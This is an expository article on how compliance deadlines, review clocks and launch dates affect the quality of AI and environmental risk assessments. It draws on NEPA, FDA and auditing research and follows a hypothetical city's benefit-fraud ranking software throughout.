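# How short compliance deadlines affect the quality of AI risk assessments

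## What a risk assessment is for, and what counts as a good one

An impact assessment, or risk assessment, is a written study of the harm a project or system could do and how to reduce it, completed before anyone decides whether to go ahead. Governments first required these studies for projects such as dams and highways, then for databases of personal information, and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI) software that helps make decisions about people. Many of the newer rules set a deadline for organisations to assess their AI systems, often while their own managers want those systems running as soon as possible. Whether short deadlines make the assessments worse depends partly on what counts as a good assessment, and researchers have argued about that for decades.

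In a hypothetical case, a city that pays housing benefit to 40,000 households wants to buy software that ranks claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent. Investigators would start at the top of the list, and the city would suspend payment on each claim while they looked into it. The main risk is that a family with an honest but unusual claim (because of irregular wages, say, or a recent move) would rank near the top and miss its rent. A sound assessment would estimate how often that would happen and to whom. It would compare the software with other ways of catching fraud, including the current one, and propose safeguards, such as continuing to pay until an investigator finds evidence of fraud.

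### Where the requirement came from

The oldest family of rules is environmental. The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in December 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. Its purpose, according to the official summary, *About NEPA*, was to make the federal government "look before it leaps". *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2012, 191 of the 193 UN members had an environmental assessment law or had signed an international agreement on the subject.

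Privacy impact assessments (PIAs) borrowed the idea to find out how a new system would affect people's privacy before it was built. The privacy consultant Clarke (2009) mentions an early 1970s city ordinance in Berkeley, California, but the first government-wide rule in Clarke's history is Ontario's. From June 1998, officials there needed a completed PIA before the provincial cabinet would approve an information technology project. US federal agencies followed under a 2002 law, and European data protection law now has its own version, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

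Algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) are the newest type of risk assessment. Canada was probably the first country to require them across its national government, through the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The directive was meant to reduce the risks that automated decisions pose to the people they affect, to federal institutions and to Canadian society. The European Union and the US government have since written their own assessment rules for AI.

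### Who writes it, who reviews it and who decides

In the invented city, the manager who runs the benefits programme writes the assessment, using facts from the software's vendor. The city's privacy officer reviews it. The director of the benefits department then decides whether to buy the software, buy it with conditions or drop the plan.

The manager who assesses the software normally also wants it, and so has a stake in the result. In Canada, for example, the senior official in charge of the programme that will use the system is responsible for the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and must publish its results before the system goes into production. As a safeguard, the Treasury Board of Canada requires more outside scrutiny of systems with a higher impact. Its directive requires no expert review at the lowest of four impact levels, but at the highest, at least two qualified experts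 must review the system and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve it.

American environmental review has the most elaborate sequence. An agency first checks whether its proposal belongs to a class of actions with known, minimal effects, in which case it can skip detailed study. If not, the agency may write a short study, the environmental assessment (EA), to find out whether significant harm is likely. If it is, the agency writes a longer environmental impact statement (EIS). Staff ask the public and other agencies what to cover, compare the proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing, and publish a draft. The public typically gets 45 days to comment on the draft (Ulibarri, Scott and Pérez Figueroa, 2019, *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*). The agency then answers the comments in a final version and records its decision. *Measuring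 the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) cites an official estimate that about 95% of reviews stop at the first step, nearly 5% are EAs and fewer than 1% are full statements.

Under NEPA, courts ask whether an agency took a "hard look" at the effects, but an agency that has done so may still pick the most damaging option. If the city worked under a similar rule, the director could read a careful assessment showing that most flagged families are honest and buy the software anyway. The assessment would have informed the director of that fact, along with anyone who later asked why the city bought the software.

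### Three kinds of time limit

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a study of drug approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, defines a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it. The city can run short of time in three ways, and a different person faces the penalty in each.

A *compliance date* is the day by which an organisation must have met a legal duty, however many assessments that takes. Suppose a new state law gives every public body until 1 July to assess all of its AI systems. The city has nine, counting the benefits software, and two people who know how to do the work. If they start on 1 January, each system gets just under six weeks of one person's time. If they start in May, it gets less than two. The date binds the city's chief information officer, who is responsible for all nine and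 has to choose which get real attention. The Treasury Board of Canada set a compliance date for its directive, giving departments one year, until 1 April 2020.

A *review clock* limits how long a single assessment or review may take once it has started. The FDA works under clocks of six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. The city's own rules might give the privacy officer 30 days from the day an assessment arrives. That limit applies to the officer but not to the manager, who may have spent four months on the draft. The clock's effect depends heavily on the *default on expiry*, which is what happens if the officer hasn't finished when the 30 days run out. If the default is approval, a backlog is enough to let the software through, whereas a default of refusal gives the manager a strong reason to send in a complete file early.

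A *launch date* is the day an organisation wants a system in use. The benefits director has told the city council that the software will be running on 1 April, when the contract for the old system ends. No law sets this date, but it leaves the manager only the weeks between the vendor's first demonstration and 1 April to assess the software. If the state legislature moved its compliance date from July to December, the city would have more time to assess its other eight systems but not this one.

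A time limit can also be too loose to have any effect. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes on a term paper. Professors who already took 15 minutes would carry on as before, while those who took an hour would have to spend less time. A study that finds no harm from a deadline may therefore have looked at one that was too loose to change anyone's work.

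### Templates, boilerplate and checkbox review

Templates, boilerplate and checkbox review are different things, though people who worry about rushed assessments tend to use the terms more or less interchangeably. A *template* is a form with fixed questions that every assessment must answer. Many AI assessment tools are questionnaires of this kind, and Johnson and Heidari (2023) note in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* that such a tool counts as "completed" once every question has an answer. *Boilerplate* is text that authors reuse across documents with little or no change. In a *checkbox review*, the reviewer confirms that the form is full without testing whether the answers are true or change anything.

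A form can be complete even when the assessment is poor. Say the city's template asks whether anyone has tested the software for errors across different groups of claimants, and the manager writes "yes". A reviewer who checks only that each question has an answer would accept this. A better reviewer would ask for the test results and learn that the vendor ran the test in another city, on claimants who were mostly pensioners. Clarke thinks that a rule demanding a PIA for every project invites "merely formal checklist-filling", and criticises the US tax authority's guidelines for treating the PIA as a product to complete rather than a process that shapes the design. This is one experienced observer's reading of laws and guidelines, and it doesn't include a count of how reviewers behaved.

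Reusing text is sometimes right, so it should be judged more carefully than it usually is. Two bridges over the same river need the same description of the river, and a new paraphrase of a statute is more likely to introduce a mistake than to remove one. In the city, the manager could rightly copy the paragraph on state privacy law and the description of the 40,000 households from last year's assessment of a different system. Copying the vendor's error rate from the city of pensioners would be wrong, because it describes other people. Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott (2019), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, argue that even legitimate reuse involves a trade-off, because it frees staff for other work but makes documents harder for the public to follow, and US courts have repeatedly condemned it in impact statements. Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022), in *Use of Boilerplate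 Language in Regulatory Documents*, examined a large set of US statements and concluded that agencies may reuse text mostly for good reasons.

### How researchers measure quality

"Quality" has two meanings here. *Procedural quality* is how carefully people carried out the assessment. *Outcome quality* is whether harms later occurred that the assessment should have caught. One would expect the two to go together on average, but they can differ in a single case. The manager could test the software properly, and an update from the vendor a year later could still cause harm. Or the manager could copy the vendor's brochure, and no harm might occur.

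Environmental researchers draw a similar line between procedural effectiveness and "substantive" effectiveness, which is whether the process achieved its purpose. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) complained in *The interminable issue of effectiveness* that most of this research has been on the procedural side. One reason is that people disagree about the purpose. A local resident may count an assessment as a success if it stops the project, and a developer may if it is cheap and quick. Emerson and colleagues conclude that there is no "one best way" to measure performance, and in practice researchers have used five ways.

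**Completeness scores.** A researcher lists what a good assessment should contain and scores a sample of documents against the list. The scores depend heavily on who is marking. In a small British study from 1993 that Cashmore and colleagues review, local planning officers judged 70% of environmental reports satisfactory, while a standard academic checklist passed only 23%. Whether the developer had consulted the officer on the report's scope affected the officer's opinion but not the checklist score. Neither method checks whether the contents are true, so the city's manager could get full marks with a made-up error rate. A document can also contain everything on the list without explaining what the information means. *Reader-Friendly Environmental Documents* quotes the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, on what impact statements often lack: "not raw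 data, but meaning".

Text similarity software splits documents into paragraphs and calculates how alike they are. One common formula, the Jaccard index, divides the number of different words two passages share by the number that appear in either. For example, "the software ranks claims from 40,000 households" and the same sentence about 9,000 households share six of eight words, so their index is 0.75. If a city manager copies another city's sentence and forgets to change the number, the index rises to 1 and the sentence is false. A correct paragraph on privacy law, copied word for word, also scores 1. Similarity scores are quick to compute for thousands of documents, but they show only that someone reused text. A person still has to read the paragraph to know whether the reuse was a mistake, and the measure misses copied passages that the author has reworded.

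If an assessment is meant to improve decisions, a researcher can check whether it changed the project. In the British studies reviewed by Cashmore and colleagues, developers modified roughly half to two-thirds of projects, though mostly through what the reviewers call "fine tuning". Planning officers in one of those studies thought the decision would have gone the other way without the assessment in only one case (3%), and that the assessment had made no difference in 47% of cases. In the rest, they credited it with useful information or better permit conditions.

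Comparing a draft with the final version avoids relying on anyone's memory. Ulibarri and colleagues sorted the sentences of 27 Californian water and energy statements into subjects such as water, habitat and climate change, and found no substantive shift in emphasis between draft and final, despite the public comments in between. Their method counts how much text goes to each subject, so an agency could rewrite its analysis of fish at the same length without changing the count. Emerson and colleagues cite a study of 16 oil and gas statements that compared predicted impacts instead and found that the expected damage fell substantially from draft to final. Neither method detects an assessment's effects before the draft, such as when the vendor drops postcodes from its model because it expects an awkward question, or a developer never proposes the worst site.

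**Later harm** is the measure closest to what people care about, and the hardest to get. Carpenter and colleagues could use it for medicines because there are records of severe safety warnings and of drugs withdrawn after approval. The city would need to count the families whose payments it stopped and then restored, and break the figure down by group. Without that count, it would have no record of the harm. A missed deadline is visible the next day, but the harm from a poor decision emerges over years, if at all. One bad outcome also proves little about one assessment, so researchers need many comparable decisions before they can use later harm to judge how people did the work.

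Few environmental reviews in the United States ever reach a judge, so court rulings that a review is inadequate are of limited use as an independent measure of quality. Ruple and Race estimate that about one NEPA decision in 450 is litigated. Lawsuits cluster on the biggest projects: *Environmental Litigation on Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* reports suits against 28% of a set of very large projects that needed a full environmental impact statement. In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), the environmental law scholar Eric Biber writes that win rates are weak evidence of the merits even of cases that reach a judge, and no evidence about projects that agencies improved because they feared a suit.

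The legal standard for a good assessment can also change. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on their environmental reviews (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that agencies won 71% of that year's federal appeals, but 92% of the 13 decided after the ruling. Better reviews are an unlikely explanation, because agencies had almost certainly written most of them before the ruling. With only 13 cases, though, the mix of agencies could account for some of the increase.

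Ruple and Race found that agencies which spend less time on their reviews face more lawsuits. Haste may lower the quality of the reviews, but the finding has other possible explanations. The federal highway and aviation agencies take longer than average and attract fewer suits, while the Forest Service, which has to weigh logging against endangered species, would face opposition however long it took. Court losses would be an even weaker measure of quality in the invented city, because a family that missed its rent would have to find out that software had ranked its claim before it could sue over the assessment.

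## Theory: why a deadline might lower quality, and why it might not

A rushed assessment may be worse simply because looking for hazards takes time. In the invented city, somebody has to ask the vendor for its test results, notice that the claimants in the test were mostly pensioners, and think of the family whose wages change every month. Carpenter and colleagues argue that deadlines similarly limit the time government officials have to collect information and deliberate, and so limit how much expertise they can bring to a problem. How much a rushed assessor misses depends on how quickly searching turns up hazards and which parts of the job the assessor drops first.

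### Hours of searching and hazards found

The US Navy had a similar problem in the Second World War, when it needed an efficient way to find enemy submarines. *On the true detection probability* (2023) traces search theory, the mathematics that came out of this, to a Navy research group and to Koopman's papers of the 1940s and 1950s. One of the field's standard formulas covers a searcher who has the same chance of finding the target in every hour, however long the search has gone on.

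As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the benefits software has six hazards, and an assessor who spends h hours looking for one of them finds it with probability 1 − e^(−h/10). The probability is 26% after three hours and 63% after ten. An assessor who divides 60 hours equally among the hazards finds 3.8 of them on average, and one who divides 18 hours equally finds 1.6. Cutting the time by 70% therefore cuts the average number found by 59%. The loss is smaller than the cut in time because the assessor finds more hazards in the early hours, with an average of 2.4 in the first 30 hours and 1.4 in the next 30.

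Assessors also have to fill in forms. Suppose the city's template takes 12 hours to complete, regardless of how much the assessor finds. The assessor then has 48 hours to search in the longer assessment and finds 3.3 hazards, but has six hours in the shorter one and finds 0.6. The same 70% cut in total time now removes 83% of the findings, because the form takes up a fifth of the longer assessment and two-thirds of the shorter one.

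But if the assessor with 60 hours spends 30 of them on background that no reader needs, and cuts all of it when time is short, the loss is only 34%.

| How the assessor spends the time | Hazards found in 60 hours | Hazards found in 18 hours | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it on searching | 3.8 | 1.6 | 59% |
| 12 hours on a form, the rest on searching | 3.3 | 0.6 | 83% |
| 30 hours on padding if there is time, the rest on searching | 2.4 | 1.6 | 34% |

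The effect of losing time also depends on how much time the assessor had. With no form to fill in, an assessor who loses 12 hours out of 120 misses about 0.2 more hazards, while one who loses 12 hours out of 18 misses about one more.

The formula treats all six hazards as equally hard to find, but some would be harder than others. An assessor would see within minutes that the software handles personal data, but might need weeks to discover that it ranks seasonal workers too high. A rushed assessor would still find the first problem, but would probably miss hazards that nobody would notice without an assessment. The formula also assumes a rather haphazard search. Someone who worked through a list without repeating checks would find hazards in proportion to the hours spent, so a 70% cut in hours would mean 70% fewer findings.

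### Visible lateness, invisible error

A manager who knows that an assessment is thin could ask for more time. Officials often don't, according to Carpenter and colleagues, because they are much more certain to be punished for missing a deadline, which is noticed at once, than for making a poor decision, which may never come to light. In the FDA's case, Congress had tied the deadlines to fees from drug companies, so missing them could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars for staff.

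As a crude example, suppose the benefits director will reprimand the city's manager next week if the assessment is late. If it arrives on time but misses a hazard, there is perhaps a one in five chance that anyone will ever trace the harm back to it. Even if that later reprimand would be three times as bad, the manager's expected loss from it is only 60% of the loss from being late (0.2 × 3 = 0.6). Handing in a thin assessment on time is therefore safer for the manager, though not for the families. Most managers also care about doing the job properly, which this calculation leaves out.

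The argument that deadlines lower quality fails where nobody punishes lateness, because officials then have little reason to cut corners to finish on time. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites a government audit which found that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions required by the Clean Air Act, and notes that courts seldom impose harsh penalties. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled US financial regulation, gave agencies a year to write more than 400 rules. By May 2023 they had written 224.

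*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) presents a mathematical model of an official who watches evidence about a case accumulate and approves it once the evidence is strong enough. Waiting gives a better estimate of how good the case is, but postpones the benefits of approving it. The model then adds a bonus for approving by a certain date. The bonus makes approval worthwhile on weaker evidence, so the official requires less evidence until the date passes, when the requirement jumps back up. Approvals come sooner on average, more bad cases get through, and the official approves nothing for a period just after the date.

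In the simulations, small bonuses hardly changed the rate of wrong approvals, somewhat larger ones raised it steeply, and beyond that it levelled off. A legislature that tried a mild penalty for lateness and saw no harm could therefore still see a sharp rise in wrong approvals under a stiffer one.

In the model, the harm comes from rewarding approval rather than from the deadline being short. The official can always let the deadline pass and keep collecting evidence, so they never have to decide before they know enough. Moving the deadline later with the same bonus produces more wrong approvals, because the standard for approval stays low for longer. If the official earned the bonus for any decision, including a refusal, they would have no particular reason to favour approval. In the FDA study, drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems later, which fits the model but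 could also be due to a shortage of time.

### When the decision comes first

Extra time is of little use to an assessor whose conclusion can't change anything. *Beware the Rush to Presumption, Part C* (Conover and Ellig, 2012) examines eight major health insurance rules that US agencies issued in 2010 to carry out the Affordable Care Act. Conover and Ellig argue that the White House had already made the main choices, so the agencies' economists had "little incentive" to analyse the rules well and probably felt pressure to support them. The White House office that reviews such analyses could normally send a bad one back, but it couldn't credibly threaten to block rules that the president wanted. The analyses scored far below those for other federal rules.

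The agencies also had little time, since the provisions took effect three, six or nine months after the law passed. That makes it hard to say how much of the poor work came from haste and how much from the decision already being settled. The two will often occur together, because politicians set short deadlines for the things they most want done.

The hurry also led the agencies to put these rules into force without first publishing a proposal for public comment. They argued that the dates in the law made the usual procedure impractical. Conover and Ellig cite earlier research which found that agencies are 50% more likely to skip this step when they face a legislative deadline. Doing so saves months, but the agency loses the chance to hear from people who know things its own staff don't. In the city's case, a tenants' group might have written in about the seasonal workers.

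The city's launch date could have the same effect. If the director's promise to the council is firm, a manager with six months would probably write a longer assessment than one with six weeks, but the software would go live on 1 April either way.

### Copying and coping

An assessor who is short of time can save hours by copying other people's text. Sociologists also have an explanation for this kind of copying that doesn't involve deadlines. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, described three reasons why organisations in the same field grow so alike. Organisations adopt the practices that more powerful bodies expect of them ("coercive" imitation), they copy others when they are unsure what works ("mimetic" imitation), and their professional staff, having trained in the same way, bring the same methods with them ("normative" imitation).

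All of this could happen in the city. The state auditor expects to see the state's template. The manager doesn't know what a good assessment of ranking software looks like, so they borrow one from a larger city. The consultant who helps with the draft has written a dozen others. The result resembles assessments that have been accepted, which reassures the auditor, but it would look the same whether or not anyone had searched for hazards. A short deadline probably makes the borrowing worse, because developing a new method takes longer.

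Ulibarri and colleagues combine this theory with another about how officials cope with overload. Procedural requirements add to their workload, and staff with more work than they can do thoroughly take shortcuts, such as pasting in last year's text. If overload is the main reason staff copy text, copying should be most common where staff are most overworked.

Some evidence links copied text to overstretched staff. The Regulatory Review's *Analyzing Regulatory Diffusion* (2023) describes research by Nou and Nyarko, who used software to find reused paragraphs in US federal rules. Reuse jumped in 2017 even though agencies issued fewer new rules that year. Nou and Nyarko attribute this partly to short staffing at the start of the Trump administration, but much else changed that year too. A study of trade agreements by Allee and Elsig, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents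 of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), found at least a hundred that take 80% or more of their contents from one earlier treaty. Governments with little capacity did much of the copying, as the overload theory predicts, but so did powerful states that had enough lawyers and wanted to spread their own rules. Ulibarri and colleagues found that most reuse in US environmental impact statements had a good reason, but they also found reuse where the same authors or consultants had written both documents. Copying alone is therefore poor evidence of haste.

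### What happens when the clock runs out

A review deadline can produce two kinds of mistake, wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and the default outcome when it expires largely determines which. Suppose the city's privacy officer has ten assessments to review in 30 days and can finish six. Of the other four, three describe sound systems and one describes a harmful system. If the default is approval, the harmful system goes live, resulting in one wrong approval. If the default is refusal, there are three wrong refusals. If the officer keeps working past day 30, there are no mistakes, but four managers have to wait.

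The best default depends on how harmful the bad system is compared with going without the three sound ones, and on how the officer reacts to the default. An officer who knows that unread files will be approved on day 30 can refuse all four on day 29, and the city ends up with three wrong refusals despite a default of approval. Carpenter and colleagues point out that rejecting a drug before the deadline often just hands the work back to the company, at much less risk to the FDA's reputation. Similarly, an officer whose boss wants approvals may approve files with little scrutiny before a default of refusal takes effect. The mistakes therefore depend on both the default and what the officer's superiors will reward or blame.

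Legislators have used missed agency deadlines both to permit activities and to prohibit them. New Hampshire's *Failure of Agency to Act* treats an application as approved if the agency misses its time limit, unless the applicant has agreed in writing to an extension. Vermont has a similar rule for zoning decisions, which takes effect on the 46th day after the hearing ends, but according to the law firm DRM the courts there don't often enforce it. They reserve it for cases that fit its purpose of curing indecision and deliberate or careless inaction by officials. Congress took the opposite approach in 1984, when it made certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste illegal if the EPA had not regulated them by a set date. Wu also describes a 1990 food labelling law with an intermediate default, which made the FDA's own proposals binding if it didn't finish its rules within 24 months.

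Lawyers call defaults of this kind "hammers", and they affect more people than the official who misses the deadline. *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. For mortgages, the act contained strict lending standards that would take effect automatically if a new consumer agency didn't write its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders who disliked those standards had a strong reason to help the agency write better ones. They sent it large amounts of data, some of which changed the final rules, and nobody sued. For debit card fees, the act told the Federal Reserve to write a limit and provided no fallback, so banks knew they could charge what they liked if a court struck down the limit. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage, and the rule was still in the courts in 2026. Lipton is arguing for hammers and picked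 these examples to illustrate the case. The examples also differ in other ways, so they show how a default can work but don't prove that it usually does.

The equivalent for AI assessments would be a rule that an organisation must switch off any system it hasn't assessed by the compliance date. The vendor of the benefits software, which may have been slow to share its test results, would then want the assessment finished. So would the manager, who might be tempted to finish it badly. Lipton also reports two older objections to hammers, that they can pull officials away from other work and that they set a timetable that can't adapt if the job proves harder than expected.

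### The case for deadlines

Much of the case for deadlines is that people are harmed while they wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) accepts that reasoned decisions take some time, but adds that unjustified delay does significant harm. Wu cites a 2017 ruling in which a US appeals court found that the EPA had taken unreasonably long to update its weak lead paint standards, leaving children at risk. Some delays are caused by incompetence, pressure from special interests, or an administration that dislikes the law it is supposed to carry out, rather than by thoroughness. In the city, if the existing way of catching fraud wrongly stops more families' payments than the new software would, every month spent assessing the software hurts the people the assessment is meant to protect.

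A compliance deadline may produce a hurried assessment where there would otherwise be none. Without the state's 1 July deadline, the city might never assess some of its nine systems. In the illustrative calculation, an assessor with 18 hours and a long form finds only 0.6 hazards, compared with none if no assessment is done. Comparing hurried assessments only with careful ones misses this benefit.

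Extra time also doesn't always become extra work. In 1955 the historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked that work expands to fill the time available, and economists have more formal reasons to expect something similar. *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2021) models a person who must finish one task by a fixed date, when the effort it takes varies from day to day. It makes sense for that person to wait for a day when the effort is low enough, so someone with a distant deadline can spend much of the extra time waiting. The Code Gardener's *Poor Decisions Made Slowly* quotes a newspaper article in which Carpenter, the FDA researcher, describes an "eleventh-hour effect", where people with a deadline put off decisions they could have made earlier. If the city's manager would start three weeks before the date in any case, cutting the time from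 three months to three weeks wouldn't reduce the time spent on the assessment.

Deadlines also speed up work, at least to a degree. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) explains that legislators usually know too little to tell an agency what to decide, so they set a date for the decision instead. According to Wu, Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines sped up federal rules by about 100 days on average, though the effect was modest for many agencies. Some of that speed came at the expense of other work, they argue, because agencies with limited staff move resources away from tasks that have no deadline. In the city, a compliance date for AI might produce decent AI assessments but leave a backlog of requests from residents who want to see their own records. Studying only the AI assessments would make the deadline look like a success.

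Longer assessments aren't necessarily better either. Ulibarri and colleagues say that boilerplate has contributed to the "ballooning length" of regulatory documents. If a rushed manager leaves out 30 pages on the history of housing policy, the assessment is shorter and probably more useful. The third row of the table covers this case. With enough padding, a shorter deadline would cause no loss at all, because an assessor who spent only 18 of the 60 hours looking for hazards could drop everything else and find just as many.

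Finally, beyond some point, more assessment isn't worth the time it takes. *The optimum speed of visual inspection*, a paper on human inspectors, uses the random search model to find the pace that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. The same calculation can be done with the made-up numbers for the city, ignoring the form. If each hour of assessment costs $500 in staff time and delay, the city should spend about 138 hours when a missed hazard costs $50,000, and about 42 hours when it costs $10,000. A 60-hour limit would be far too short in the first case and longer than needed in the second. Carpenter and colleagues, whose findings are among the main evidence against deadlines, allow that a deadline may do more good than harm if it speeds up decisions enough. But the city pays for the hours, while the families suffer most of the harm from errors, so the people who set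 the limit are likely to set it too low.

### What would tell the two sides apart

The most direct test would be to give similar assessors the same system and different amounts of time, then count how many known hazards each one finds. If the search formula is roughly right, cutting the time should reduce that count only a little when time is generous and a lot when it is already short. If people mostly pad their work to fill the time, assessors with fewer hours should write fewer pages but find about as many hazards.

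Outside an experiment, the people or cases with less time may differ from the rest in ways that also affect quality. *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality*, a study of patent filings, found lower-quality applications at the end of the month, when many were due, but those applications were also more complex. Hard cases take longer, so more of them are finished close to the deadline, which can make the deadline look more harmful than it is. A change in the law that shortens the time for everyone at once gives a better comparison, provided that staffing and the mix of cases stay about the same.

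It would also help to know what assessors leave out when rushed and when they start work. Leaving out the policy history would support the defenders of deadlines, while leaving out the error test or the comparison with other ways of catching fraud would support their critics. Start dates matter because an extension won't help if people just start later.

If Conover and Ellig are right, longer deadlines should improve assessments very little where managers have already announced a launch. They should help more if the problem is a shortage of hours. To measure the effect of compliance dates, researchers would have to count the systems that went unassessed at similar organisations without a date. They would also have to follow up refusals, which is hard. Carpenter and colleagues excluded unapproved drugs, partly because the FDA didn't have consistent data on them, so they could test whether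 deadlines let bad drugs through but not whether deadlines kept good ones out.

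## Controlled tests of assessors and of assessment tools

Accounting researchers have run tests much like this one since the 1970s. Financial auditors check a company's accounts, usually against a fixed reporting date. A researcher can plant errors in invented records, give some auditors less time than others, and count the errors each one finds. Like AI assessors, auditors depend on documents from the organisation they are checking, and they follow a standard programme for part of the job and use their own judgement for the rest. But accounting has fairly settled rules about what counts as an error, so it is easier to mark auditors than it would be to mark the city's manager.

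### Structured programmes under pressure

McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, had auditors test a company's inventory under different amounts of time pressure. Some followed a structured programme, which listed the steps in detail, and others had looser instructions. Perry (2015) explains in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* that McDaniel scored each of four questions about the inventory by multiplying how accurately the auditor handled the evidence by how adequate their sample was. An auditor who was 90% accurate but took half the sample they needed would score 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

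When there was little time pressure, the structured programme made auditors more effective, more efficient and more consistent. According to a review by Pietsch and Messier (2017), *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, auditors became even more efficient but less effective as the pressure rose, whichever programme they had. The search formula predicts the same pattern, because people find the most in the early hours of a search.

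In McDaniel's earlier dissertation, as summarised in *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* (Mocadlo, 2016), auditors with a structured programme who ran short of time skipped some steps entirely and finished the others, while those with looser instructions tended to do a little of everything. Skipped steps are easier for a reviewer to spot than hurried ones if the auditor leaves them blank. An AI risk assessment template that requires an answer to every question probably leads assessors to write thin answers for steps they would otherwise have skipped.

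### The task that comes second

Mocadlo also ran a new experiment with 113 auditors, who had about three years' experience on average. They had two tasks, each of which should take around ten minutes. Some auditors had 25 minutes for both tasks and others had 15, and all of them chose which task to do first. In one task, they compared five sales with the shipping records to look for three planted errors. In the other, they estimated what a company would have to pay workers who had handled a hazardous chemical. They could work quickly from company-wide totals, or get a better estimate by taking longer to use figures for each country and size of claim. Mocadlo scored the estimate from 0 (missing or wrong) to 3 (the most detailed method).

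| Auditors' choice | Average score | With 25 minutes | With 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales first (67 auditors) | Sales errors found, out of 3 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| | Estimate, out of 3 | 1.94 | 0.94 |
| Estimate first (46 auditors) | Estimate, out of 3 | 2.21 | 1.93 |
| | Sales errors found, out of 3 | 2.16 | 1.19 |

Mocadlo predicted that hurried auditors would protect the sales check, because a reviewer can easily see whether it is right, and skimp on the estimate, because a crude estimate still satisfies the instructions. Only the auditors who started with the sales check did this, and over the whole sample the difference between the two tasks wasn't statistically significant. A simpler reading that fits both groups is that whichever task came second lost about half its score. The auditors also chose their own order, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

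Even on the simpler reading, it matters which task people leave until last. About 59% of the auditors left the estimate until last. The order of the instructions had a large influence, as 43 of the 56 auditors who read about the sales first began with them, compared with 24 of the 57 who read about the estimate first. A hurried manager in the invented city would probably work through the state's template from the top, and would therefore leave the question about who might lose their rent until last if it is on the last page.

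Other experiments give some support to Mocadlo's prediction that judgement suffers most. In *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, Bowrin and King (2010) gave 63 public accountants a simple task and a complex one. A shorter time limit hurt their work mainly on the complex task. Pietsch and Messier describe a study by Braun in which hurried auditors were no worse at recording inventory errors but paid less attention to signs of possible fraud. In another, by Asare and colleagues, time pressure reduced how deeply auditors tested but not how many areas they covered. An assessment done that way would cover every heading in little depth.

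*Accountants and Time Pressure* (Arnold, Hayne and colleagues, 1997) reports that students made worse judgements when they lost money for taking longer. The 20 students judged how large an error in a company's accounts would have to be to matter. They earned money for accuracy, and in half the cases they also lost a dollar for each minute their group took. With the penalty, their average error rate rose from 24.8% to 32.0%, though with so few people the result was only just statistically significant.

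Experiments give mixed evidence on whether assessors under time pressure protect the riskiest work. Mocadlo told some auditors that the account behind the estimate was high-risk, and they did no better on it. This was a weak test, because only about half of the participants could recall the risk ratings correctly afterwards. In an experiment by Coram and colleagues, auditors under time pressure cut their samples only when the risk was low.

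### Deadlines, blame and warning

A deadline can also change how serious a problem seems. *Do Auditors' Perceptions of Materiality Change in Response to Approaching Deadlines?* (Bennett, 2012) gave auditors a written case about a flaw in a company's financial controls. The versions varied how close the year-end deadline was and whether the auditor or the client had caused the delay. Auditors rated the flaw as less serious when the deadline was close and the delay was their own fault. Auditors at fault were also willing to retest fewer items and accept a higher failure rate among them. When the case was set after the deadline, they rated the flaw as more serious again.

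The deadline in Bennett's story led the auditors to judge the flaw more leniently, even though they had just as much time to think about it. The city's manager could be in the same position after putting off the assessment until March and then finding a problem a week before the launch.

Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, distinguished between a shortage of budgeted hours and an early deadline. They asked 135 auditors to predict how the team on a hypothetical audit would behave if it had 20% fewer hours, a deadline that left 20% less time, or both. The auditors expected either cut to make the work worse, and both together to be worse than one. These results are predictions about a hypothetical team, and only 29% of the auditors who received the questionnaire returned it. The distinction is still useful because people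 who run out of budgeted hours can work unpaid in the evenings, but an early deadline leaves them fewer evenings in which to do so.

Time pressure has also improved auditors' work. In experiments by Glover that Perry describes, auditors judged the risk of errors in a company's accounts from a short case, then from a longer one that added irrelevant details. The extra details moved their judgements towards the middle of the scale, but less when they were in a hurry. This supports the argument that a shorter deadline can be harmless, or even helpful, if it makes people ignore irrelevant details.

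Pietsch and Messier try to reconcile the two sets of findings with an old idea from psychology, that moderate pressure improves performance and high pressure damages it. This idea can explain almost any result unless researchers specify in advance the level of pressure at which performance peaks. McDaniel thought that even the lowest time pressure in auditing was at that peak, in which case any extra pressure would harm performance.

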